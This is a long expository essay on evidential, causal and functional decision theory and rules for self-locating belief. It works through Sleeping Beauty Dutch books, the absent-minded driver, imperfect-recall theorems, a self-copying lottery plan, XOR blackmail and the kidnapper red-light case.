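The argument depends on Beauty treating her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. She can tell the two situations apart by the room's colour, but they are symmetric, because swapping the colours leaves the probabilities and stakes unchanged. If she accepts in white, it is hard to see why she would refuse in black. Conitzer compares this to seeing someone treat a person on her left kindly. It would be strange to then expect her to be kind only to people on her left.

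Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black room. She would then value the opposite bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and refuse it. Conitzer grants that this might be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of her brain make the decisions in white and black rooms. But the scan might equally have shown that colour has no influence on her decisions, and EDT still has a problem even if it arises only in that case.

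The correlation does not have to be perfect. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose alike in the other room. Let r be that confidence. If the second coin landed opposite, accepting now changes her expected winnings by 9 from this room and by 9 × (2r − 1) from the other, a total of 18r. The advantage of accepting is then

(2/3) × 18r − (1/3) × 24 = 12r − 8

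This is 3.88 at 99%, and positive whenever r is above 2/3.

Conitzer traces the loss to a selection bias. If Beauty accepts the opposite bet whenever she can, she loses 24 in each world where Tuesday is grey and gains 18 in each of the others, so her average over all four worlds is (−24 + 18 + 18 − 24)/4 = −3. Waking in a white room rules out the world with a black Monday and a grey Tuesday, which raises the average to (−24 + 18 + 18)/3 = 4. The calculation still includes her winnings from black-room bets, but it now excludes the only world where a black-room bet loses. Waking in a black room likewise excludes the only world where a white-room bet loses.

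This explains why being a halfer no longer helps. In the ordinary problem, a halfer who follows EDT chooses as she would if she acted on her prior, because she counts the wakings only once. In the coloured rooms, each world that Beauty has not ruled out contains exactly one waking like her present one, so halfers and thirders have the same probabilities. But if she follows EDT, she still counts two bets, because her decisions in the black and white rooms are similar, though she can tell them apart. The proof that the two rules usually agree does not apply here, because the utility of the excluded worlds now depends on her act.

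### Two Beauties and one account

Conitzer's example also works without memory loss. In another version, two Beauties, White and Black, think alike, cannot communicate and share a bank account whose value both want to maximise. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and with probability 1/2 both do. Beforehand, each takes half of the grey bet, and each half wins 11 if only one Beauty wakes and loses 10 if both do. Each Beauty who wakes can then take the opposite bet, which wins 9 if both are awake and loses 24 if she is the only one.

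When White wakes, she assigns probability 2/3 to Black being awake too. She expects Black to choose as she does, so accepting is again worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4. Both accept when they can, and the account loses 2 whether one wakes (22 − 24) or both do (−20 + 18).

White knows who she is and what day it is, and ordinary Bayesian updating gives her 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The loss therefore depends on the shared account, but not on any disputed view about self-locating belief. If White cared only about her own winnings, she would value the opposite bet at −2 and refuse it, as a selfish copy refuses Christiano's bet. The original coloured rooms case needs no shared account, because a single Beauty keeps the winnings from both days.

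Conitzer concedes that a certain loss shared by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than one person's loss, since rational people can also do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, White and Black want exactly the same thing.

### Dutch books against causal decision theory

CDT avoids both of these Dutch books if Beauty is a thirder. She values Briggs's waking bet at (1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × 5 ≈ −3.3 and the opposite bet at −2, so she refuses both. More generally, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that a thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante expected winnings in every additive game. A game is additive if each choice adds its own amount to the total regardless of the other choices, and no choice affects when Beauty wakes or what she sees.

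When her choices interact, Beauty can do badly even if her beliefs are not in doubt. Conitzer describes a game with no coin, in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that she presses Left on both other days, or Right on both, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, while an EDT agent presses Left every time and receives $200.

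Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, also constructs a Dutch book against CDT, using a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. Together with Hitchcock's bets against CDT halfers, it threatens CDT whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. Korzukhin's diagnosis is that CDT lets an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible. For example, if Beauty is certain that she will make the same choice on both days, accepting on one day and refusing on the other is such an outcome.

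Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a CDT agent loses money in expectation without any memory loss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Whatever the buyer believes about her prediction, he must assign at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. CDT values buying that box at no less than 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys one. But the box he chooses contains money only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent buys nothing because it assigns a 25% probability of containing money to whichever box it considers buying.

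To make the loss certain, the seller approaches the buyer on Monday, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects his Tuesday self to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

An updating EDT agent who faces the coloured rooms can be exploited in the same way. On Sunday, she foresees that she will accept the opposite bet whenever she can, and she values this at −3. If a bookmaker offers to withdraw the bet for a fee of 2, she pays. Her foresight also doesn't protect her from Conitzer's original book. If she refuses the grey bet, she still expects to lose 3 on the opposite bet, whereas accepting both bets limits her loss to 2.

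### What a loss over time can prove

A Dutch book over time shows that an agent's earlier and later judgements disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Some philosophers deny that such a disagreement is irrational. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that practical rationality concerns decisions rather than outward actions, and rejects arguments that infer what a rational agent believes from how it behaves over time.

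The 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends a halfer who follows CDT and is certain to lose 5 on a version of Hitchcock's bets. At each waking, she can control only her current choice. If she will accept the waking bet on the other day, refusing it today would lower her expected result from −5 to −15. The post concludes that she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with herself and is choosing as well as she can.

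An EDT agent cannot use this defence, because she evaluates her choices on both days together, but she has a similar one. In a white room, accepting the opposite bet leaves Beauty with a certain loss of 2. Refusing leaves her with only the grey bet, which now has an expected value of (1/3) × 22 − (2/3) × 20 = −6. The certain loss is better by her current beliefs, so she regrets only the grey bet.

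Another reason to doubt the argument for Bayesian updating from Dutch books over time is that a similar argument supports Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that an agent's present probability for a claim should equal the probability it expects to have later. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that this principle appears to have many counterexamples. Somebody who expects to lose her memory or become irrational should not adopt her future opinions now, even though a bookmaker could exploit the difference. Briggs therefore distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. Neth (2023) adds in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* that agents who are unsure how they will react to evidence may reasonably make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss.

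These explanations do not apply to the two Beauties. White forgets nothing and knows how she will update. Before the experiment, she has a 3/4 chance of waking, and if she wakes, she will give probability 2/3 to Black's being awake too. Her expected later probability that both wake is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as her present one. Her beliefs satisfy Reflection, and the loss comes from the way she combines them with EDT.

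Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a change of mind can be harmless if something happens between the two decisions that could justify a new perspective. Nothing like that happens between the Monday and Tuesday decisions about the boxes, so they find CDT's inconsistency there especially hard to defend. An updating EDT agent has a better case by this test, because Beauty sees the colour of her room between the grey bet and the opposite bet. She would still have done better to commit in advance to refusing the opposite bet, if she could. If she cannot, the dispute is over whether the world she has ruled out should still count when she decides.

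## Which rules for self-locating belief bring choices back in line with the prior?

An EDT agent that wants to avoid these losses but keep updating can look for a different update rule. Philosophers have proposed several rules for self-locating belief, and one of them usually leads an EDT agent to the choices it would make by acting on its prior.

### Three rules

Let E be the agent's present evidence and P(w) the prior probability of world w. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who have evidence E, and T(w) the number of observers in w altogether. Beauty counts as a separate observer each time she wakes. Each rule multiplies P(w) by a factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If only Beauty's wakings count as observers, the rules give these probabilities of heads:

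| Rule | Factor for world w | Heads, on waking | Heads, after she learns that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | N(w) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) over all observers | N(w) / T(w) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Minimal SSA | 1 if N(w) > 0, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SIA multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so her weights are 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 2, and she is a thirder. An agent that follows SSA reasons as if it had been picked at random from all the observers in its world, so it multiplies the prior by the fraction of them who have its evidence. Every waking gives Beauty the same evidence, so that fraction is 1/1 for heads and 2/2 for tails, and she is a halfer. When she learns that it is Monday, the fraction for tails falls to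 1/2, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3, which is Lewis's answer.

SSA's answers depend on the reference class, the observers the agent includes in T(w). If Beauty also counts herself on Sunday, her probability of heads on waking is 3/7 instead of 1/2. If she counts many other people, the probability approaches the thirder's 1/3.

Minimal SSA limits the reference class to observers who have exactly the agent's evidence. T(w) then equals N(w), so the factor is 1 in any world with at least one such observer. Beauty wakes on Monday whichever way the coin fell, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns it is Monday. Piccione and Rubinstein defined general versions of SIA and minimal SSA for agents with imperfect recall, which Tewolde and colleagues call generalised thirding and generalised double halving.

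### Counting the copies once

Suppose that a bet pays X(w) to each observer in w who has evidence E, and that these observers all choose alike. An EDT agent that cares about their total winnings multiplies X(w) by N(w), whatever its rule for forming beliefs. It accepts the bet if the relevant sum over worlds is positive:

- SIA: sum of P(w) × N(w)² × X(w)
- SSA: sum of P(w) × N(w)² / T(w) × X(w)
- Minimal SSA: sum of P(w) × N(w) × X(w)

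The sum for minimal SSA is the same as the prior-based agent's test. Under minimal SSA, the probability of a world doesn't depend on how many copies it contains, as long as there is at least one, so the agent counts copies only in the EDT calculation.

In Christiano's calculator bet, both SIA and SSA over all the copies give the statement a probability of 0.99, and an EDT agent using either rule bets at the squared odds. Under minimal SSA, a copy updates only on the fact that somebody sees "true". In a vast universe somebody sees it whether or not the statement is true, so the copy leaves the probability at 1/2 and risks at most $99 to win $1, as the prior recommends.

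The choices match the prior's exactly even with few copies, provided that their calculators err independently. Minimal SSA gives the statement a probability of about 90% with 12 copies and about 61% with 100, but the limit on acceptable betting odds is 99 to 1 in both cases. This is because, if the statement is false, the average number of copies who see "true" equals the chance that anybody sees it multiplied by the average number who see it when somebody does.

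But these are strange beliefs for somebody who has just consulted a reliable calculator. They also lead to bad choices if a copy is selfish. In a vast universe, a selfish copy that cannot tell itself from the others would refuse to risk more than $1 to win $1, although 99% of the copies who take such bets on seeing "true" win. Minimal SSA corrects the choices of an EDT agent that cares about all its copies, but it is doubtful as a general account of what to believe.

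### The absent-minded driver

The number of copies can also depend on what the agent chooses, as it does for Piccione and Rubinstein's driver. With 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for missing both, continuing at each junction with probability p gives his trip an expected value of

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at his original plan of p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

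At a junction, an EDT driver treats his choice of p as evidence about what he does at every junction on this trip, including any he has already passed. Every trip reaches the first junction, so under minimal SSA, being at a junction doesn't rule out any possible trip. He still calculates the expected payoff of each p as 4p − 3p² and chooses p = 2/3.

Under SIA, he gives double weight to trips that reach both junctions. This raises the probability of such a trip from p to 2p/(1 + p). A trip that reaches the second junction is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p on average, so he maximises

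2p/(1 + p) × (4 − 3p)

The best p by this measure is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. At the original plan of 2/3, SIA raises the probability that the trip reaches the second junction from 0.67 to 0.8. The risk of leaving at the first exit therefore seems smaller than it did at the start, so he leaves too often. He expects about 1.67 from his new plan, but its ex ante value is only 1.28.

This driver differs from the one who ends up continuing with probability 4/9 (leaving with probability 5/9). That driver estimates his location from the plan he has followed so far, and a change of plan affects only what lies ahead. For an EDT driver, a change of plan is also evidence about the past.

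With SSA, the result again depends on the reference class. If the driver counts only his moments at junctions, he continues with probability 2/3, as under minimal SSA. If he also counts one moment before he set off, he continues with probability √13 − 3, or about 0.606. The more outside observers he adds, the closer this probability gets to the one under SIA.

A CDT driver considers only what he causes at the present junction and expects to follow his plan at the other. Under SIA, if he plans to continue with probability p, he gives probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first junction and p/(1 + p) to being at the second. Continuing gains him 4 − 3p at the first junction and loses him 3 at the second, so its advantage over leaving is

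(4 − 3p − 3p) / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

This is zero only at p = 2/3, so he too keeps to the best plan. Under minimal SSA, he splits the probability of a two-junction trip equally between the two junctions. This gives too little weight to being at the second junction, so he settles on continuing with probability 0.743.

| Driver's beliefs | EDT: probability of continuing | EDT: value of the trip | CDT: probability of continuing | CDT: value of the trip |
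|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal SSA | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| SIA | 0.528 | 1.275 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The expression 4 − 6p is also the slope of V(p). Tewolde and colleagues show that, in general, a CDT thirder's expected utility for an act, multiplied by the expected number of visits to the decision, equals the rate at which the plan's ex ante value changes as the act becomes more likely. The thirder considers changing one decision and weights that change by how often he makes the decision, which has the same effect as considering a tiny change at every visit.

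### What the theorems establish

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in a 2022 working paper that the same pairings work in any game with one forgetful player. An information set is a group of decision points the player cannot tell apart, and a plan gives the probability of each act at each information set. The player accepts a plan if, at every information set she might reach, she would not prefer to act differently there while following the plan at all the others. If she follows EDT, she assumes she would make the change at every visit to that information set, whereas under CDT she assumes she would make it only on the current visit.

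Tewolde and colleagues restate and re-prove the result, which has two parts:

- If a plan is best ex ante, a player who follows EDT with generalised double halving accepts it.
- If a player who follows EDT with generalised double halving accepts a plan, a player who follows CDT with generalised thirding accepts it too.

It follows that a CDT thirder also accepts every best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this in 1997. If the player never visits the same information set twice in one play of the game, the two belief rules agree and so do the two decision theories, so the two halves of the theorem are equivalent.

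The converse is true for EDT if there is only one information set, as in the driver's problem and ordinary Sleeping Beauty. In such problems, any plan that an EDT agent with minimal SSA accepts is a best plan. With two information sets this can fail, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. She receives 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. If she plans to go left both times, changing either choice alone would leave her with nothing, so she accepts the plan. She would still accept it if the prize for going right both times were a million. An agent that uses UDT 1.0 can get stuck on the "$10" answer in the same way.

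A CDT thirder can accept a bad plan even with one information set. Suppose a driver on a longer road earns 6 if he passes two exits and leaves at the third, and otherwise earns nothing. If he plans to leave at every junction, continuing at just one junction would still earn him nothing, so CDT gives him no reason to change. An EDT driver would see that continuing at each junction with probability 2/3 is worth 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or about 0.89.

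The theorems therefore show that an agent with the right combination of beliefs and decision theory has no reason to abandon a best plan, but the agent may still fail to find one.

Finding a best plan can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP. The problem is NP-hard even in games with one information set and at most three moves. In such games, an EDT agent with minimal SSA accepts exactly the best plans, so under a standard assumption about computation, there is no fast general way to approximate those plans either. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that rough approximations become feasible for EDT if the number of acts at each information set is limited, while for a CDT thirder they are feasible without that limit.

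*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on 61 problems of this kind. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for a best plan, finished on 28% of them, and on none whose decision tree had more than about 100,000 points. Algorithms that look only for a plan that a CDT thirder would accept could handle trees with millions of points. In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, these algorithms found equally good plans. However, Tewolde and colleagues also constructed an example in which the algorithms settle on an arbitrarily bad plan.

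### Treating predictions as copies

In these games, one player makes all the correlated choices, at points she cannot tell apart. Newcomb's problem does not obviously fit this description. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot affect what is already inside.

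However, if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might itself be the simulation. If it thinks this is 50% likely and wants the real agent to be rich, CDT favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates how far this approach extends.

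In one of their examples, a predictor is right 75% of the time. She might toss a coin, simulate the agent if it lands tails, and fill the box at random if it lands heads. The agent then chooses once after heads and twice after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, so a thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer gives 1/4. With $1,000,000 at stake, CDT agents of both kinds take one box. If the prize is only $2,500, taking one box is still better ex ante. It is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, against 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625 for taking both. A CDT thirder also takes one box, because the expected gain from doing so is (1/3) × $2,500 − (2/3) × $1,000, or about $167. A CDT halfer calculates the gain as (1/4) × $2,500 − (3/4) × $1,000 = −$125 and takes both.

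Not every predictor can be modelled as running a fixed number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalise thirding so that the agent gives more weight to being a predictor or twin whose behaviour responds more strongly to the agent's policy. If the response is smooth (differentiable), a CDT agent with these beliefs accepts every policy that is best ex ante by EDT's standard.

It may also accept very bad policies. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dorothea has a twin who must decide twice without remembering the first occasion. The twin behaves like somebody who runs three simulations of Dorothea each time and usually copies the majority. As a CDT thirder, Dorothea accepts cooperating with probability 0.88, the best policy, worth about 2.19. But she also accepts cooperating with probability 0.36, the worst possible policy, worth about 1.68.

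The approach fails for some problems in which the other party's behaviour changes abruptly with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one such problem, a CDT agent rejects the single best policy under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. The conditions are that the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of itself if the copy might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

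### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (2011) avoids the choice between belief rules because the agent doesn't need a probability of being one copy rather than another. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to whole worlds, works out which other agents' decisions are linked to its own, and chooses the joint decision with the highest expected utility.

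Suppose that at each waking, Beauty can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x, so she will pay up to about 67p, the same as a thirder who ignores her other waking. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, always buying is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x, so she will pay up to 50p. Armstrong infers that people who seem to disagree about probability may simply have different aims.

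We also cannot tell from Beauty's bets alone whether she is a halfer or a thirder, since an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder would pay the same for the coupon. Armstrong's theory is in effect a way of acting on the prior, so it is no reassurance to somebody who thinks an agent should act on its updated beliefs. To use the theory, the agent must also know which decisions are linked.

### Where the match fails

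Minimal SSA does not bring choices back in line with the prior if the agent's act matters in worlds where nobody has the agent's evidence. Once Bob has stolen from Alice, she discards the worlds without a theft under all three rules, so she still has no reason to take revenge.

The match can also fail when agents with different evidence make correlated choices. Suppose Christiano's copies wear numbered badges. Copy 57 now knows that copy 57 saw "true", which had a 99% chance if the statement is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Minimal SSA therefore gives the statement a probability of 0.99, not 1/2. If the badges don't influence how the copies decide, copy 57 still expects everyone who saw "true" to choose as it does. It will again accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

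Conitzer's coloured rooms have the same structure, with the colour in place of the badge, so an EDT agent with minimal SSA still accepts the opposite bet. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* mentions a simpler game with two symmetric information sets, in which an EDT halfer also fails to make the choice that is best ex ante.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the player takes her choice as evidence only about decision points she cannot tell apart. If Beauty reasoned that way, she would refuse the opposite bet.

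Beauty could also avoid the loss if she treated white and black as the same evidence. Every world contains a waking in a white or black room, so minimal SSA would leave all four worlds at 1/4, and she would value the bet as she did before the experiment. But she can see that her room is white, and this rules out a world. To know that she should ignore the colour, she must work out which of her decisions are correlated. Her beliefs would then depend on the decision she faces, and it is hard to see what they would add to acting on the prior.

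An EDT agent also cannot safely ignore correlations between different information sets. The player who chooses left or right twice stays with the worse plan because she does not treat her first choice as evidence about her second. If she expected to make the same choice both times, she would go right and receive 2.

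## Can an agent make good news likelier by copying itself?

The absentminded driver's plan affects how many times he reaches a junction. An agent that could copy itself would have far more control over how many observers share its evidence. Finnveden points out that such an agent, following EDT and updating by SIA, would buy a bad lottery ticket and plan to copy itself if it won, because the plan would make it confident of winning.

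### The lottery plan

In Finnveden's example, the agent cares only about how much money a charity receives. It can donate $10, or spend the $10 on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. On average the ticket brings in $1, so the agent should donate. But it can cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers buying the ticket and, only if it wins, creating 1,000 copies in the state of mind it is in now, while it is still choosing. It has to commit in advance, because once it knows it has won, making copies does nothing more for the charity.

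If the agent adopts the plan, 1,001 observers have its present evidence after a win and only one does after a loss. SIA multiplies the prior probabilities by these numbers:

- Win: 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01
- Loss: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The probability of a win is then 10.01/11 = 0.91, and the expected donation is $91. If the agent donates instead, there are no copies and the charity receives $10. The agent therefore buys the ticket.

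Suppose 100 agents adopt the plan and one of them wins. Then 1,100 observers have had the evidence, and 1,001 of them (91%) are the winner or the winner's copies. The probability is therefore accurate as an average over observers. But the charity receives $100 from the whole group, when it could have received $1,000.

This is not the double counting of the calculator bet. There, the agent also multiplied its winnings by the number of copies, whereas here the charity gets $100 however many copies exist. The trouble comes from SIA alone, because the number of observers now depends on the act. Write N(w, a) for the number of observers in world w who have the agent's evidence if it does a. An EDT agent that uses SIA gives an act the value

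[sum over w of P(w | a) × N(w, a) × U(w, a)] / [sum over w of P(w | a) × N(w, a)]

The denominator is the expected number of observers, which is 11 for the lottery plan and 1 for donating. The agent maximises the average donation per observer, which it can raise by adding observers to the worlds where the donation is large. Eleven copies would be enough to make the plan look better than donating.

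Under minimal SSA, the agent updates only on the fact that somebody has its evidence. This is true whether the ticket wins or loses, so the probability of a win stays at 1% and the agent donates. A prior-based agent also values the plan at $1. SSA over all observers doesn't help much if the agent counts many other people among the observers.

### Two explanations

Jesse Clifton, replying to Finnveden on LessWrong, agrees that the plan is bad but blames EDT. Clifton thinks the lottery shows especially clearly that it is silly to choose an action because it would be good news. SIA adds to the strangeness by favouring worlds with more copies, but Clifton would judge that feature of SIA separately. Clifton suggests using a theory based on counterfactuals instead, so that the agent considers what would happen if it chose differently. The agent could then keep updating.

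Another commenter replied that wanting good news about one's own decisions is not wrong in itself. A critic would have to show cases where it leads to a mistake, and the only ones the commenter knew of involved self-locating updates. If there are no others, the problem is combining EDT with those updates.

A good test would be a case with no copies and no doubt about who or where one is.

### XOR blackmail

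Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes such a case, in which a researcher extracts $100 million from a program that trades on the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version in which a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. This "exclusive or" gives the problem its usual name, XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky, in *Termite dilemma*, objects that it isn't blackmail in the normal sense, because the predictor did not put the termites there.

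If the letter arrives, a homeowner who follows updating EDT pays. If she pays, she can infer that she has no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that she has them, so she loses $1,000,000.

Suppose 10,000 homeowners face the same predictor and 1% of them have termites. If they would all pay, the predictor writes to the 9,900 whose houses are sound and collects $9.9 million. If they would all refuse, he writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing. Either way, 100 houses are infested. Under the prior, a policy of paying costs each owner an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A policy of refusing costs an average of $10,000, so an EDT agent that acts on its prior refuses.

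Some familiar defences of EDT fail here. A smoker can say that she has already learned about her genes from her desire to smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the homeowner pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She also pays if she already knows that she will.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends paying. Once the letter has arrived, the homeowner logically cannot refuse and find no termites, so DiGiovanni sees no mistake in acting on that fact. An EDT agent that foresees the problem can still commit itself to refusing. DiGiovanni also thinks plans like the lottery one have the same structure as XOR blackmail and pose no new problem.

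The lottery formula supports this comparison. If the homeowner would pay, one observer holds the letter when the house is sound and none does when it has termites, and the numbers are reversed if the homeowner would refuse. In both problems, the agent's act changes which worlds contain its evidence, but not the prior probabilities of those worlds. However, minimal SSA prevents the lottery plan but not the payment, because it discards any world in which nobody has the letter.

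If paying is a mistake, the commenter was wrong to blame only self-locating updates, because the homeowner knows exactly who and where she is. But some kind of updating is still involved, since the same EDT agent refuses to pay if it acts on its prior.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another example, in which the agent receives no evidence. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, so EDT values it at −$900 and she takes the $1. Acting on the prior gives the same result, since she has nothing to update on. This supports Clifton, although the agent goes wrong only because she starts out expecting to take the $1. If she had expected to take the $100, she would have taken it.

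### Paying to see more red lights

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case that needs no predictor. Their title comes from David Lewis, who complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news" and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, but Isaacs and Levinstein think it was a poor example because people still disagree about whether to take one box, and other theories recommend doing so for reasons unrelated to good news.

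In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light matches the coin 90% of the time, with green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

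If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be in the second round and looking at a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Paying therefore lowers his probability of torture, so under EDT he should pay.

Imagine 1,000 prisoners like John, 500 of whom will be tortured:

| | Red lights seen after tails | Red lights seen after heads | Share of red lights seen after tails |
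|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays on red | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 45 red lights on each side and saves nobody. In effect, John pays now to get evidence that he paid in an earlier round. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send some false warnings too, so that each warning is less alarming.

They also use the example against a traditional argument for EDT. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to end up richer than people who take two, and defenders of EDT argue that this makes one-boxing the rational choice. But John's kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and the payers end up with less money.

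John doesn't know which round he is in, so the choice of belief rule matters at first. Under one rule discussed by Isaacs and Levinstein, which works like minimal SSA here, a red light is evidence only that John sees red at least once. The probability of torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, whether he pays or not, so he keeps his money.

To get around this, they add a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay on red and 86.7% if he does. Isaacs and Levinstein say all the major views of self-locating belief agree on these figures. The brightness of the light defeats minimal SSA in the same way as the colour of the room does in Conitzer's example. So the commenter cannot blame SIA in particular.

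But the argument is directed at EDT agents that update. According to the prior, John has an even chance of being tortured whether his policy is to pay or to refuse, so paying only costs him money. An EDT agent that acts on its prior would therefore refuse to pay, as it would in the lottery and XOR blackmail.

### Do counterfactual theories escape?

In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. It considers everyone who runs or predicts the same procedure, so it cooperates with an exact copy, as an EDT agent does. But it ignores correlations that don't depend on the procedure. A homeowner who follows FDT reasons that a different decision would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying does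 not cause the house to be sound, and neither theory implies that John should pay.

FDT as published does not have the agent condition on what it observes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, EDT and CDT agents update on their observations, while an FDT agent uses an observation only to identify which output of its procedure it is choosing. This is close to acting on a prior. Clifton's proposal is different, since it combines a counterfactual theory with updating. Whether that combination works depends on the theory and on the problem:

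| Agent | Adopts the lottery plan? | Risks $1,000 to win $1 in the calculator bet? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | Yes | Yes |
| FDT with SIA | Only if it already expects to | Yes |
| CDT with SIA | No | No |
| Prior-based EDT | No | No |

In the lottery, a CDT agent with SIA that already expects to follow the plan will abandon it. Of the total weight of 11, 10 belongs to copies, whose choices no longer affect the charity. An original agent with a losing ticket has a weight of 0.99 and would gain the charity $10 by donating instead. An original with a winning ticket has a weight of 0.01 and would cost the charity $90 by donating. Switching to donation therefore gains (0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $90)/11, or about $0.82.

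Clifton expects FDT to avoid the plan too, but allows that someone might construct a similar case against counterfactual theories. The lottery is close to such a case. If an FDT agent with SIA expects to donate, it expects no copies, gives the ticket a 1% chance of winning, and donates. But if it already expects to follow the plan, it is 91% confident that the ticket wins. Even if it is a copy, it treats its choice as settling what the original agent did. If it holds the 91% fixed while comparing its options, buying is worth $91 and donating $10, so it has no reason to change its mind.

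*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 forum post, suggests a possible solution. It proposes, for other reasons, that an FDT agent should forget what it has observed about anything that depends on its decision. The number of copies depends on the decision to follow the plan, so an agent that forgot this evidence would presumably return to 1% and donate.

That would not help with the calculator bet, because the calculator's display doesn't depend on whether anybody bets. An FDT agent that updates on the display also counts the winnings of every copy that saw the same display, so it accepts the same squared odds as an EDT agent. *Operationalizing FDT* reaches the same conclusion about Sleeping Beauty, where FDT with SIA leads by default to odds of 4 to 1. In the post, FDT agents therefore give up the self-locating update too.

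Clifton has said that the updating agent's behaviour in the calculator bet is not obviously wrong, and so can accept this result. For anyone who thinks that behaviour is wrong, replacing good news with counterfactuals solves only half of the problem.

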